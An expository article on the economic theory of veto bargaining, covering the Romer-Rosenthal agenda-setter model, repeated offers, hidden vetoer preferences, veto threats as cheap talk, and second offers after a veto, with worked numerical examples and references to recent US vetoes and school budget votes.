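# Veto Bargaining under Incomplete Information: Repeated Offers, Private Preferences and Persuasion

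## The basic model of 1978: an offer to a vetoer whose preferences are known

In veto bargaining, one party proposes a change and another either accepts it or rejects it and keeps things as they are. The second party cannot amend the proposal or make her own. Economists and political scientists use the theory to study legislation, public budgets and appointments, asking who gains under this rule and why some proposals fail or pass only after a delay.

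There are many examples in the United States. In December 2025 President Trump vetoed two bills, one to help finance a water pipeline in Colorado and one about tribal land in the Everglades. The House then fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the vetoes, according to the Associated Press story *House refuses to override Trump vetoes as Republicans stick with president*. School districts in New York State put their budgets to local voters every May. Voters passed 645 budgets in 2026 and defeated 29, according to *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (2026), a fact sheet from NYSUT, the state teachers' union. A district whose budget is defeated may hold one more vote in June. If it loses again, it must adopt a contingency budget that collects no more in local tax than the year before. Appointments can work the same way. The trustees of the University of Florida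 choose its president, but a state board must confirm the choice (Associated Press, 2025). In June 2025 that board voted 10 to 6 against the trustees' unanimous pick, Santa Ono, according to CBS News' *Former University of Michigan President Santa Ono rejected*.

### Proposer, vetoer and status quo

The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Economists of the time usually assumed that competition between candidates pushes public spending to the level the median voter likes best. Romer and Rosenthal objected that in many places there is no such competition. A school superintendent or public agency alone writes the budget proposal, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending is set by a fallback already fixed in law, such as last year's spending or no spending.

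The party that alone can make offers is now called the proposer, and the party that accepts or rejects them is the vetoer. The policy that stays in force without agreement is the status quo. All policies lie on one line, which might measure the size of a budget or how far a law departs from the present one. By convention, the status quo is at 0 and the proposer's ideal point, the policy he likes best, is at 1. The vetoer's ideal point is v. Both parties have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each likes a policy less the further it lies from their ideal point in either direction. When the vetoer is a group, such as the voters of a school district, v is the ideal point of the voter whose vote decides the outcome.

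The literature commonly measures a party's loss from a policy a in two ways. Linear loss is the distance between a and the party's ideal point. Quadratic loss is the square of that distance, so loss grows disproportionately with distance. Under either formula, bargaining depends on each party's gain, which is its utility from the outcome minus its utility from the status quo. With quadratic loss, the vetoer's gain from policy a is v² − (a − v)² = a(2v − a), and the proposer's gain is 1 − (1 − a)².

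### What the vetoer accepts and what the proposer offers

Suppose the proposer knows v and can make a single offer. The solution starts with the vetoer's reply. She accepts a policy if it is no further from her ideal point, v, than the status quo, 0, is. If v is above 0, she therefore accepts every policy from 0 to 2v. At exactly 2v she is indifferent, and the convention is that she accepts, since otherwise the proposer could win her consent by offering slightly less. If v is below 0, she accepts only policies between 2v and 0, none of which the proposer prefers to the status quo.

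The proposer then picks the policy in her acceptance range that lies closest to 1:

- If v is at most 0, he offers 0 or makes no offer, and the status quo stays.
- If v lies between 0 and 1/2, he offers 2v, the last point that she accepts.
- If v is 1/2 or more, he offers his own ideal point, 1.

When v = 0.3, the vetoer accepts anything from 0 to 0.6, and the proposer offers 0.6. Under quadratic loss, she loses 0.09 at both the status quo and 0.6, so her gain is zero, while his is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. An offer of 0.7 would raise her loss to 0.16, and she would veto it. An offer of 0.3, her favourite, would give her a gain of 0.09 but cut his to 0.51, so he has no reason to make it.

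She might wish to announce that she will veto everything above 0.3. If the proposer believed her, 0.3 would be his best offer. But if he offered 0.5, accepting would bring her a gain of 0.05 and a veto would bring nothing, so she would accept, and he knows it. He can therefore offer the point at which she is indifferent between accepting and vetoing, which leaves her with no gain whenever v lies between 0 and 1/2. She gains only when v is above 1/2, because she then strictly prefers the proposer's own ideal point to a veto, and he has no reason to go beyond it. With v = 0.8, he offers 1 and she gains 0.6. A vetoer who wants even more change than he does, say with v = 1.5, still gets 1, because her veto cannot make him go further.

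### Power without vetoes

No veto occurs in this model, because the proposer knows which offers would fail and does not make them. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, a review of the theory and its use for the American presidency, concluded that the strength of the veto power cannot be inferred from the frequency of vetoes. A vetoer at 0.3 holds the policy down to 0.6 without ever using the veto, whereas the policy would be 1 if there were no veto power. So the high passage rate of New York's school budgets is compatible with voters having a great deal of influence over what school boards propose, or very little.

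The model extends easily to veto overrides. The override pivot is the legislator whose vote completes the two-thirds majority. Cameron and McCarty showed that the proposer needs the consent of only the president or the pivot, and so tailors the offer to whichever would accept more. If the president's ideal point is 0.3 and the pivot's is 0.4, the offer is 0.8, and the president signs a bill he dislikes because his veto would fail.

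Romer and Rosenthal were most interested in the effect of the status quo. If it falls from 0 to some lower point q, a vetoer with ideal point v accepts everything up to 2v − q, so a worse status quo lets the proposer extract more. For v = 0.3, a status quo of −0.2 raises the winning offer from 0.6 to 0.8. They illustrated this with a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although in ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size of the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one, as long as replacement is worthwhile at all. They also warned about "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before Congress under which programmes would have to justify their whole budget afresh. If agencies control the proposal and the alternative is no programme at all, the reform might enlarge the budgets it was meant to cut.

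They also saw a way to test the idea in Oregon, where a school district that wanted to spend above a legal limit needed its voters' approval. The limit depended on a tax base from 1916 that had grown by 6 per cent a year, so districts with a low base in 1916 faced a harsh fall-back decades later for reasons that had little to do with current needs. If school boards control the agenda, those districts should spend more, other things being equal. If competition leads to the spending the median voter wants, the fall-back should make no difference.

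The model's obvious problem is that vetoes happen. Both bills that Trump vetoed had passed Congress unanimously, according to KSL's *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*, and the Associated Press reported that the White House had issued no veto threat and that the vetoes surprised the sponsors. Voters also reject school budgets. The school boards' association reported in NYSSBA's *Voters approve 96% of school district budgets* (2026) that 98 per cent of budgets needing a simple majority passed in the first round, compared with 66 per cent of those needing 60 per cent of the vote to exceed the state's tax cap. A higher threshold shifts the decisive vote to someone who wants less spending, but a board that knew this voter's ideal point would ask for less. Some boards probably misjudged what they could get. Romer and Rosenthal had assumed a "world of certainty" and said that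 imperfect information was a necessary next step. Most of the later theory is about hidden preferences, which do produce vetoes.

### Repeating the offer

The model also simplifies by allowing only one offer. In practice, a legislature can pass a new bill after a veto, and a school board can often return with a smaller budget. Primo (2002), in *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, proved that the vetoer does not profit from refusing the first offer and waiting for a better one. The outcome is the one that Romer and Rosenthal found for a single round, however many rounds the parties have and however impatient they are.

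The proof for a fixed number of rounds works backwards from the last round. Suppose that each veto leaves the status quo in force for that round, while an accepted policy is permanent. Take v = 0.3 again, with linear loss, and let both parties value the next round at 0.9 times the present one.

1. In the last round the game is the one-offer game. The proposer offers 0.6, which leaves the vetoer with a loss of 0.3, the same as under the status quo.
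2. One round earlier, a veto costs her 0.3 now and 0.9 × 0.3 in the last round, 0.57 in all. Accepting a policy b costs her its distance from 0.3 in both rounds, that is, 1.9 times that distance.
3. The factor 1.9 multiplies both sides of the comparison and drops out. She again accepts exactly the policies from 0 to 0.6, and he again offers 0.6.

The same argument extends the result back to the first round. When v is above 1/2, the vetoer prefers the proposer's ideal point to the status quo and expects to end up there even after a veto, so vetoing only delays the improvement.

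Without a last round, we cannot reason backward from the end, but another argument works. Suppose that v lies between 0 and 1/2, and let M be the largest gain that the vetoer could obtain in any equilibrium. If she refuses today, she gains at most M tomorrow, which is worth only 0.9M to her now. She therefore accepts any offer today that gives her slightly more than 0.9M, so the proposer never needs to give her more than that. M therefore cannot exceed 0.9M, which is possible only if M is zero. This may be surprising, since infinitely repeated games usually have many equilibria. Those equilibria rest on credible punishments, and Primo pointed out that neither party can punish the other here, because each can always keep the status quo. He suggested that term limits may therefore do little to weaken a president's veto.

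The result depends on the policy being a single number. Duggan and Ma (2017), in *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, studied a fixed proposer who faces several voters over policies with several dimensions, such as a budget with many items. Voters there accept policies worse than the status quo because they fear that the proposer will otherwise pass something even worse with a different majority. The more patient the voters are, the closer the outcome typically comes to the proposer's ideal point. A lone vetoer does not face this danger, since nothing can pass without her.

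### Tools for hidden preferences

When only the vetoer knows her ideal point v, v is called her type. The proposer starts with a prior belief, a probability distribution over the possible types. He revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing what she does, which means that he discards the types that would have behaved differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose v is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the vetoer rejects a final offer of 0.8. Types of 0.4 and above would have accepted, so the proposer now knows that v lies between −1 and 0.4. The chance that she wants any move in his direction has fallen from 1/2 to 2/7.

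The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. A gain that arrives one round later is worth δ times as much. The patient limit is the case in which δ is close to 1, so a one-round delay barely reduces the value of a gain.

Theorists predict behaviour using perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each party's plan to be optimal at every point in the game, given its beliefs and the other party's plan. This excludes empty threats, such as the vetoer's vow to refuse everything above 0.3. Beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) adds the usual condition that the proposer's own offers do not directly change his belief about the vetoer, since he knows nothing about her that she does not.

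Commitment is the ability to bind oneself in advance, for instance to a rule never to improve on a rejected offer. A proposer who knows v doesn't need it, because he already gets the best policy for him that the vetoer would accept. Commitment can become useful when v is hidden, because a vetoer may gain by pretending to have a different v. A vetoer with v = 0.55 would be offered 1 and gain 0.1 if the proposer knew her type, but she would be offered 0.6 and gain 0.3 if she could pass for a vetoer with v = 0.3.

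### The uniform example

We can compare bargaining rules using the uniform example, in which v is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and the proposer's gain from policy a is 1 − (1 − a)². If both parties learn v before the offer, the proposer follows the rule derived above, and his gain from offering 2v is 1 − (1 − 2v)² = 4v − 4v².

| Vetoer's ideal point | Probability | Policy | Proposer's average gain | Vetoer's average gain (quadratic loss) |
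|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 | 2v | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The proposer's expected gain is 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/12, or about 0.417, and the vetoer's is 1/8. If the proposer could impose his ideal point, he would always gain 1 and she would lose 1 on average, so the right to refuse is very valuable to her even though she never uses it. No procedure can give the proposer more than 5/12 in this example as long as the vetoer knows her own ideal point and can insist on the status quo, because he already gets the best policy that each type would accept.

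## Hidden preferences and veto threats (1979 to 1989)

Romer and Rosenthal dropped their earlier assumption of certainty in a 1979 article, the first model in which the proposer is uncertain about the electorate. A school board may know its district well but not know who will turn out, and therefore whose ideal point will decide the vote. A legislature may be just as unsure about a president who has said little about a bill. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, cite the 1979 article as an example of a model in which the proposer may make only one proposal. This is the simplest setting for studying the effects of hidden preferences.

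### One offer to an unknown vetoer

The vetoer still accepts an offer a if v is at least a/2, but the proposer has only a prior belief about v, so he can only assign each offer a probability of passing. A higher offer gives him more if it passes but is less likely to pass.

Let F(x) be the probability that v is below x, f(x) the density of v at x, and g(a) the proposer's gain from policy a. His expected gain from offering a is g(a) × [1 − F(a/2)]. Suppose he raises the offer slightly. With every type who still accepts, his gain grows at the rate g′(a). But he loses the types who were only just willing to accept, and with each of them he loses the whole of g(a). Those types sit at a/2, which moves half as fast as a. The best offer balances the two effects:

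g′(a) × [1 − F(a/2)] = ½ × f(a/2) × g(a)

In the uniform example, types from a/2 to 1 accept, which has probability (1 − a/2)/2. The proposer gains 1 − (1 − a)², or a(2 − a), if the vetoer accepts, so his expected gain is a(2 − a)²/4. This is highest at a = 2/3. The vetoer accepts that offer if v is at least 1/3, which has probability 1/3. The proposer then gains 8/9, so his expected gain is 8/27, or about 0.296. The vetoer would accept an offer of 0.4 with probability 0.4, but the proposer would gain only 0.64, for an expected gain of 0.256. If the proposer offered his own ideal point, he would succeed with probability 1/4 and have an expected gain of 0.25.

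The proposer's best offer, 2/3, fails two times in three. Most of these vetoes are unavoidable, because half of all types have v below 0 and refuse any move in his direction. The avoidable ones come from types between 0 and 1/3, who make up a sixth of the total. A vetoer with v = 0.3 turns down 2/3, although both parties would have preferred 0.5 to the status quo. Neither has made a mistake, since she prefers the status quo to 2/3 and he made the offer with the highest expected gain. If the possible types extend down to 0, a single offer always carries this risk, because any offer a above 0 is rejected by types between 0 and a/2. When voters reject a school budget, the board may therefore have judged them as well as anyone could.

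Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, 2023) solved the same problem with v uniform between any negative number and 1, and found that the best offer is always 2/3. Types below 0 reduce the expected gain from every offer in the same proportion, so they don't affect which offer is best. A proposer who becomes more doubtful that any deal exists therefore has no reason to be more generous unless his beliefs about the types who might accept also change.

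The proposer's attitude to risk does matter. With linear loss, his gain from policy a is simply a, and his expected gain in the uniform example is a(2 − a)/4, which rises until a = 1. He therefore offers his ideal point, even though it will be vetoed three times in four. With quadratic loss, he gains little from moving policy the last part of the way to 1, so he offers less than 1 for a better chance of agreement.

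Hidden preferences lower the proposer's expected gain from 5/12 to 8/27 and raise the vetoer's average gain from 1/8 to 4/27, but not every type of vetoer benefits. If the proposer knew that v was 0.4, he would offer 0.8 and leave the vetoer with no gain. When he doesn't know v, he offers 2/3, which gives her a positive gain. Types above 5/6 do worse when v is hidden, because they prefer 1 to 2/3 and he would have offered them 1 if he had known v. These types would therefore like to tell him their preferences.

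### Two possible vetoers

Cameron and McCarty showed the same trade-off with only two types, an extreme vetoer with ideal point e and a moderate one with a higher ideal point m. Both want some change, so e is above 0. The proposer has linear loss and believes that the vetoer is extreme with probability π. He can play safe and offer 2e, which both types accept. Or he can be bold and offer 2m, or his own ideal point if 2m is above 1, which only the moderate type accepts. There are three cases:

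- If m is at most 1/2, he makes the bold offer when π is below 1 − e/m.
- If m is above 1/2 and e is below 1/2, he makes it when π is below 1 − 2e.
- If e is 1/2 or more, both types accept his ideal point and no veto occurs.

If e = 0.2 and m = 0.4, the safe offer is 0.4 and the bold offer is 0.8. The bold offer is better for the proposer if (1 − π) × 0.8 > 0.4, that is, if the extreme type is less likely than the moderate one. With quadratic loss, the two offers would be worth 0.64 and 0.96 to him, and he would make the bold offer only if π were below 1/3.

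The example also shows why vetoes are more likely when the two sides are further apart. If the proposer's ideal point is 0.6 instead of 1, his bold offer is 0.6, which is only 0.2 better for him than the safe one, and under linear loss he makes it only if π is below 1/3. If his ideal point is 0.4 or lower, both types accept an offer at that point. Cameron and McCarty predicted more generally that vetoes are more likely the further apart the two sides are expected to be, and they reported a parallel result for the distance between the proposer and the override pivot.

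If the proposer's ideal point is again 1, the moderate type would like the proposer to think she is the extreme type, because she would then get her ideal point of 0.4 instead of 0.8.

### Speaking before the offer

Presidents usually comment on a bill before it reaches them. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, routinely issues "statements of administration policy", and some of these threaten a veto. Economists call such a threat cheap talk because it has no direct effect on the president's payoff and does not bind the president. Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, studied whether cheap talk could still affect the outcome. In his model the vetoer, who alone knows v, speaks first. The proposer then makes one offer, and she accepts or vetoes it. Messages have no fixed meaning, so what the proposer can infer from one depends on which types send it.

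The vetoer cannot credibly report the exact value of v, her favourite policy. If the proposer believed her report and offered twice that number, a vetoer with v = 0.4 would report 0.2 and get 0.4. Every type between 0 and 1 would likewise report half her true v, so the proposer would be wrong to believe these reports.

Matthews proved that talk can lead to at most two different offers. To see why, suppose that different messages lead to different offers, and let b be the lowest offer above the status quo. Now take a message that leads to a higher offer c. Any type who sends it and means to accept must like c at least as much as b, so her ideal point is at least (b + c)/2, and she would accept anything up to b + c. The proposer could therefore raise c a little without losing any of these types, and he would keep raising it until he reached his own ideal point, 1. So every message that does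 not lead to b must lead to an offer of 1. (A message that led him to offer 0 would have the same result as a veto.) The message that leads to b amounts to a veto threat, and the one that leads to 1 amounts to a promise to go along.

In the uniform example, the equilibrium with threats follows in four steps. Let p be the offer that the proposer makes after a threat.

1. The vetoer threatens if she prefers p to 1. The type who is indifferent lies halfway between them, at t = (1 + p)/2. Types below t threaten and types above t do not.
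2. If there is no threat, the proposer knows that v is at least t, which is above 1/2. All these types accept 1, so he offers 1.
3. If there is a threat, he knows that v is uniform between −1 and t. Types from a/2 to t accept an offer a, so his expected gain is proportional to (2t − a) × a(2 − a). It is highest where 3a² − 4(1 + t)a + 4t = 0.
4. In equilibrium this best offer must be p itself. Putting a = p and t = (1 + p)/2 into the equation gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The dividing type t is then about 0.793.

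Vetoer types above 0.793 have a probability of about 0.104, and the proposer gains 1 from them. Types between 0.293 and 0.793, which have a probability of 1/4, threaten a veto and then accept 0.586, giving the proposer a gain of 0.828. Types below 0.293 threaten and then veto. They would refuse 1 as well, so they lose nothing by threatening. The proposer's expected gain is 0.104 + 0.25 × 0.828, or about 0.311, compared with 0.296 without communication.

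A threat wins a compromise because it lets the proposer rule out the types most favourable to change. Those types would have accepted a high offer and were part of his reason for making one. The types close to refusing remain, so raising the offer is as risky as before, but he would gain from it with fewer types. He therefore lowers the offer from 0.667 to 0.586. According to Kartik and colleagues, Matthews showed that this holds beyond the example, and the offer after a threat is always below the one the proposer would make without talk.

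She may still veto the compromise, because a threat reveals only that v is below 0.793. The proposer faces the same trade-off as before over a narrower range, and his best offer again loses some types who wanted a smaller change. Matthews called it ironic that the vetoer never vetoes the proposer's favourite policy, since he offers it only when she has signalled that she will accept it. Every veto in the model follows a threat and a concession. A president's veto of a bill that Congress has softened doesn't show that softening it was pointless. Here the concession wins over the types between 0.293 and 0.333, who would have refused 2/3.

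Types between 1/2 and 0.793 are bluffing when they threaten, since they would accept 1 if the proposer insisted on it. They make up about one in six of those who threaten. More than half of those who threaten have v below 0 and would refuse any offer the proposer might want to make. He can't tell these types apart, so he makes the concession to everyone who threatens.

### Who gains from talk

Both sides do better on average in the uniform example, but some types of vetoer would have preferred silence.

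| Vetoer's ideal point | Outcome without talk | Outcome with threats | Effect on her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.293 | Veto | Threat, then veto | None |
| 0.293 to 0.333 | Veto | Threat, then 0.586 | Gains |
| 0.333 to 0.626 | 0.667 | Threat, then 0.586 | Gains |
| 0.626 to 0.793 | 0.667 | Threat, then 0.586 | Loses |
| 0.793 to 0.833 | 0.667 | No threat, then 1 | Loses |
| Above 0.833 | 0.667 | No threat, then 1 | Gains |

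The chance to speak can hurt a vetoer. Without communication, the proposer would offer 2/3, which is close to ideal for a vetoer with v = 0.7. Once he interprets threats, she must either threaten and get 0.586 or refrain and get 1, because he also draws a conclusion from her silence. She does better by threatening, but her gain is slightly smaller than before, 0.477 instead of 0.489.

The averages for the three cases so far are as follows, with quadratic loss for both parties.

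| Rule | Proposer's expected gain | Vetoer's average gain | Chance that the status quo stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer knows v | 0.417 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| v hidden, one offer | 0.296 | 0.148 | 0.667 |
| v hidden, vetoer speaks first, one offer | 0.311 | 0.155 | 0.646 |

Talk recovers only about an eighth of what the proposer loses by not knowing v, and it prevents few vetoes. In other cases it achieves nothing. If the proposer in the uniform example had linear loss, he would offer 1 with or without talk. If types below some t threatened, his best reply would be to offer t, type t's favourite policy. Types slightly above t would then prefer to threaten too, and this would continue until everyone threatened and the threat carried no information.

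Cameron and McCarty described a similar failure with a few types. Suppose the three types who want change are at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. After a threat, the proposer would offer either 0.4 or 0.8. The type at 0.6 would accept the proposer's ideal point, 1, but both offers are closer to her own, so she threatens too, and again everyone sends the same message. Threats convey information only if some types like the proposer's ideal point well enough to give up the compromise.

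### Whether the proposer listens

Even where informative talk is possible, the model also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the proposer ignores whatever the vetoer says. She then has no reason to make her message informative, so he is right to ignore it. In the uniform example, he again makes the single offer of 2/3. The model therefore makes two predictions, and choosing between them requires a further argument.

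One argument is that the proposer is better off listening. He could offer 2/3 whatever he heard, so he reacts to a threat only if he expects to gain by it. The vetoer's interest is less clear. Her average gain is higher with talk, but she knows her type when she speaks, and types between 0.626 and 0.833 would rather he ignored every message.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, proposed a test that does not rely on averages. An equilibrium passes if the type whom the others have least reason to imitate does at least as well in it as she would if she could prove who she was. They called this condition "no incentive to separate". In Matthews's model, that type is the one most favourable to change. In the uniform example she has v = 1 and would get 1 if the proposer knew it. The babbling equilibrium fails because she gets only 2/3 when he ignores her, while the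 informative one passes because she gets 1.

Chen and colleagues showed that the informative equilibrium always passes the test in Matthews's game, and that an informative equilibrium exists whenever the babbling one fails. With quadratic losses and a uniform prior, the babbling equilibrium passes only if there is no informative one. Their deeper argument for the test comes from the standard cheap-talk model, in which the listener chooses a policy and nobody has a veto. They added either a small chance that some speakers are honest and some listeners believe them, or a small penalty for lying. In the limit, as these additions shrank to zero, the equilibria in which higher types send higher messages satisfied the test. They extended the test to veto threats by analogy, without repeating the proof, so the case for it is weaker in Matthews's model.

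An older and stricter test, from the economist Joseph Farrell, rejects an equilibrium if the vetoer could make a credible new statement of the form "my ideal point is in this range". The statement is credible if exactly the types in that range would gain when the proposer believed it and replied with his best offer. The babbling equilibrium fails because types above 5/6 could identify themselves and get 1. The informative equilibrium fails too. Suppose the vetoer says that v is between 0.25 and 0.543. If the proposer believes her, his best offer is 0.5, which all these types accept. Types below 0.25 would refuse 0.5, and types above 0.543 prefer what they already get, so only the types she named gain.

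Chen and colleagues noted that Matthews's game often has no equilibrium that passes Farrell's test. In those cases the test gives no basis for choosing among the equilibria and does not predict what would happen instead. It does give some reason to doubt that real bargainers would stop at two messages, especially if they can explain themselves at length. The case for the informative equilibrium over the babbling one still seems good, mainly because the proposer gains by listening and the types most favourable to change have a strong incentive to reveal themselves.

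### Threats and promises that bind

All this assumes that a president loses nothing by breaking a threat. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, compare Matthews's account with a rival one by Ingberman and Yao, in which a threat is a commitment that carries a penalty if broken. Such a threat can work even when the proposer knows v, because it changes what the vetoer is willing to accept, whereas a threat in Matthews's model works by giving the proposer information. Take the vetoer with v = 0.3, who could not credibly vow to refuse everything above 0.3. If breaking the vow lowers her payoff by 0.05, she will accept nothing above 0.5, because beyond that point her gain over the status quo is smaller than the penalty. The proposer then offers 0.5 instead of 0.6. If the penalty is 0.09 or more, he can do no better than 0.3.

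The proposer would also gain from committing to his response in advance. Suppose that in the uniform example he could bind himself to answer any threat with 1/2 instead of 0.586. Types between 0.25 and 0.75, still a quarter of all types, would accept the compromise. Types between 0.75 and 0.793 would now find it too small a change and ask for 1. His expected gain would rise from 0.311 to 0.3125. Without commitment the promise is not credible, because after hearing a threat he would prefer to offer about 0.566. Kartik and colleagues made this point in general terms and showed that a proposer who can commit often does better still by offering a menu of policies.

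## A second offer after a veto (1990s to 2004)

A proposer can sometimes make a second offer after a veto. Ali and colleagues open their article with President Obama's July 2016 message vetoing a bill and promising to sign it if Congress sent it back with his concerns addressed. A New York school board can likewise put a smaller budget to a second vote. Primo proved that a second offer makes no difference when the proposer knows the vetoer's ideal point. When he doesn't know it, he can learn from a rejection and then make a smaller proposal. But a vetoer who foresees this may reject an offer she prefers to the status quo in order to get a better one, which political scientists call a strategic veto.

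### Two types and a risk of breakdown

Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000) uses a two-round model to study how presidents win concessions from a hostile Congress. Cameron and McCarty later worked through a simple version in which the vetoer is either extreme, with ideal point 0.25, or moderate, with ideal point 0.6, and both sides have linear loss. The proposer believes she is extreme with probability π. If she vetoes his first offer, bargaining breaks down with probability ρ and the status quo stays. Otherwise he makes a second and last offer.

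With a single offer, he would propose his ideal point, 1, if π were at most 1/2, and otherwise the safe 0.5. With two rounds he can try "haggling", offering 1 first and 0.5 after a veto. This is an equilibrium under the following conditions:

1. The moderate type must accept 1 at once. She gains 0.2 from it. If she vetoes, she gets 0.5 with probability 1 − ρ, which would give her a gain of 0.5. She therefore accepts only if 0.2 is at least 0.5 × (1 − ρ), that is, if ρ is at least 0.6.
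2. The second offer must be the proposer's best reply to a veto. It is, because only the extreme type vetoes, so he knows whom he faces.
3. Haggling must beat offering 0.5 straight away. It gives him 1 − π + π(1 − ρ) × 0.5, which is at least 0.5 if π is at most 1/(1 + ρ).

When ρ is 0.6, the proposer haggles for any π up to 0.625. If π is 0.55, he gains 0.56 on average, compared with 0.5 from his best single offer. The chance of another offer thus makes him willing to risk a veto when he would otherwise have made a safe offer.

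The risk of breakdown, ρ, makes the moderate type more willing to accept a tough first offer. If ρ is below 0.6, she would veto an offer of 1, but the proposer can still start with a lower offer and concede more after a veto. The highest first offer she accepts is 0.7 + 0.5ρ. At ρ = 0.2, she gains 0.4 by accepting 0.8 and expects the same 0.4 from a veto. So the more likely a second round is, the less he can ask for at first, and the smaller the concession that follows a veto.

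Cameron linked ρ to the importance of the bill. In a later essay, *The Presidential Veto*, he explained that a veto usually kills a minor bill because floor time in Congress is too scarce to spend on it again. Major bills have powerful backers and often return, as welfare reform did under President Clinton.

### When a second chance helps and when it hurts

The haggling proposer above gained from his second chance, but he can also lose. Suppose that the vetoer's ideal point is either 0.2 or 0.45, with linear loss, and that the proposer's gain equals the policy. There is no risk of breakdown, but both sides value a gain in the second round at 0.9 times its size. (A breakdown risk of 0.1 would lead to the same sums.)

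The low type accepts a final offer of up to 0.4, and the high type accepts one of up to 0.9. If the high type has probability 0.4, a single offer of 0.9 gives the proposer an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so he prefers to offer 0.4, which both types accept.

With two rounds the proposer can do better. If the high type expects an offer of 0.4 after a veto, vetoing gives her a gain of 0.4 later, which is worth 0.36 to her now. She gains 0.9 − a from an offer a above her ideal point, so she accepts anything up to 0.54. The low type refuses 0.54, and the proposer then offers 0.4. His expected gain is 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.432. The high type would have accepted 0.9 if she had compared it only with the status quo, so her foresight lowers his gain considerably.

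Now let the high type have probability 0.6. A single offer of 0.9 has an expected value of 0.54 to the proposer, and he would choose it if he could make only one offer. If he can make two, the high type has a reason to refuse 0.9 in the first round. If she always accepted it, a veto would prove that he faced the low type. He would then offer 0.4, so the high type would do better to veto the first offer. If she always refused 0.9, he would learn nothing from a veto and would offer 0.9 again, because he still thought the high type likely. She would then gain nothing by waiting, and would accept any first offer slightly below 0.9.

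In equilibrium the high type accepts 0.9 with probability 7/15, so the first offer passes with probability 0.6 × 7/15 = 0.28. A veto lowers the probability of the high type from 0.6 to 4/9. At that belief, final offers of 0.4 and 0.9 are worth the same to the proposer, and he offers 0.9 again. His expected gain is 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.511.

| Plan | High type has probability 0.4 | High type has probability 0.6 |
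|---|---|---|
| One offer of 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| One offer of 0.9 | 0.360 | 0.540 |
| 0.54, then 0.4 | 0.432 | 0.468 |
| 0.9, then 0.9 if it may still succeed, otherwise 0.4 | 0.360 | 0.511 |

The second chance raises his gain from 0.40 to 0.432 in one case and cuts it from 0.54 to 0.511 in the other. The loss comes entirely from delay, because the high type ends up with 0.9 either way but takes it a round late more than half the time. In this example, the second round helps him if the probability of the high type is between 2/9 and 1/2, hurts him if it is higher, and makes no difference if it is lower. The extra round lets a proposer who would play safe with one offer look for a high type, but it hurts one who would be bold, because the vetoer knows that he might relent.

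### Many types, concessions and deadlines

Assuming a continuum of types, Cameron and McCarty predicted that Congress makes concessions when it passes a vetoed bill again, that each version has some chance of being signed, and that the president may veto every version even if bargaining does not break down. They also predicted that some types of president veto the first bill strategically.

To illustrate with the uniform example, suppose that a second round is certain and that neither player loses anything by waiting. In the equilibrium with falling offers, the vetoer accepts the first offer if v is above t, the midpoint of the two offers. After a veto the proposer knows that v is uniform between −1 and t, as he did after a veto threat, so his best last offer solves the same equation as before. Anticipating this, he first offers about 0.805, and if she vetoes it, he offers about 0.521.

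- Types above 0.663, with probability 0.168, accept the first offer.
- Types between 0.402 and 0.663 prefer 0.805 to the status quo but veto it, and then accept 0.521.
- Types between 0.261 and 0.402 veto 0.805 because they dislike it, and also accept 0.521.
- Types below 0.261 veto both offers.

The proposer's expected gain is about 0.317, compared with 0.296 from a single offer and 0.311 when the vetoer speaks first. The vetoer's average gain also rises, to about 0.159, and the chance that the status quo stays falls to 0.630. Vetoing the first offer serves the same function as the veto threat in Matthews's model. If the proposer opened with his ideal point, 1, the outcome would be the same as with threats, since types below 0.793 would veto and then be offered 0.586. He does slightly better because he can choose a different opening offer.

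The concession depends on what the proposer learns from a veto. Cameron also studied a proposer who hopes to override the veto but doesn't know who the override pivot will be. Cameron and McCarty noted that if chance selects a new pivot in each round, the proposer makes the same offer as he would with one round, because he learns nothing from a failed override about the next one. When he is instead unsure about the president's preferences, his concessions also make the bill more attractive to the pivot, so Cameron and McCarty predicted more override attempts on repassed bills than on first versions.

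Two further predictions concern the chance of another round. When the president and Congress disagree, the president is more likely to veto important bills than minor ones, Congress is more likely to pass them again, the concessions are smaller and a second veto is more likely. Vetoes of important bills should also become rarer at the end of a legislative session, because a president who can't hope for a later bill has no reason to veto strategically. Cameron and McCarty expected Congress to respond with tougher final offers, but not tough enough to cancel this effect. In the uniform example, the final offer is actually milder. If only one round remains, the proposer offers 0.667 and is vetoed with probability 0.667. If another round is coming, he opens with 0.805 and is vetoed with probability 0.832. Cameron tested both the concession and the deadline predictions on American vetoes since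 1945.

### Why a known last round strengthens the proposer

These results all assume that the second offer is the last and that both sides know it. In the uniform example, types between 0 and 0.261 veto 0.521, although both parties would prefer some smaller change to the status quo. After the second veto, the proposer would like to offer such a change but cannot. If he could, some of the types who now accept 0.521 would hold out for the next offer. The deadline therefore has the same effect as a promise never to improve his offer, without anyone having to believe the promise. Ali and colleagues concluded that a short horizon gives the proposer considerable commitment power.

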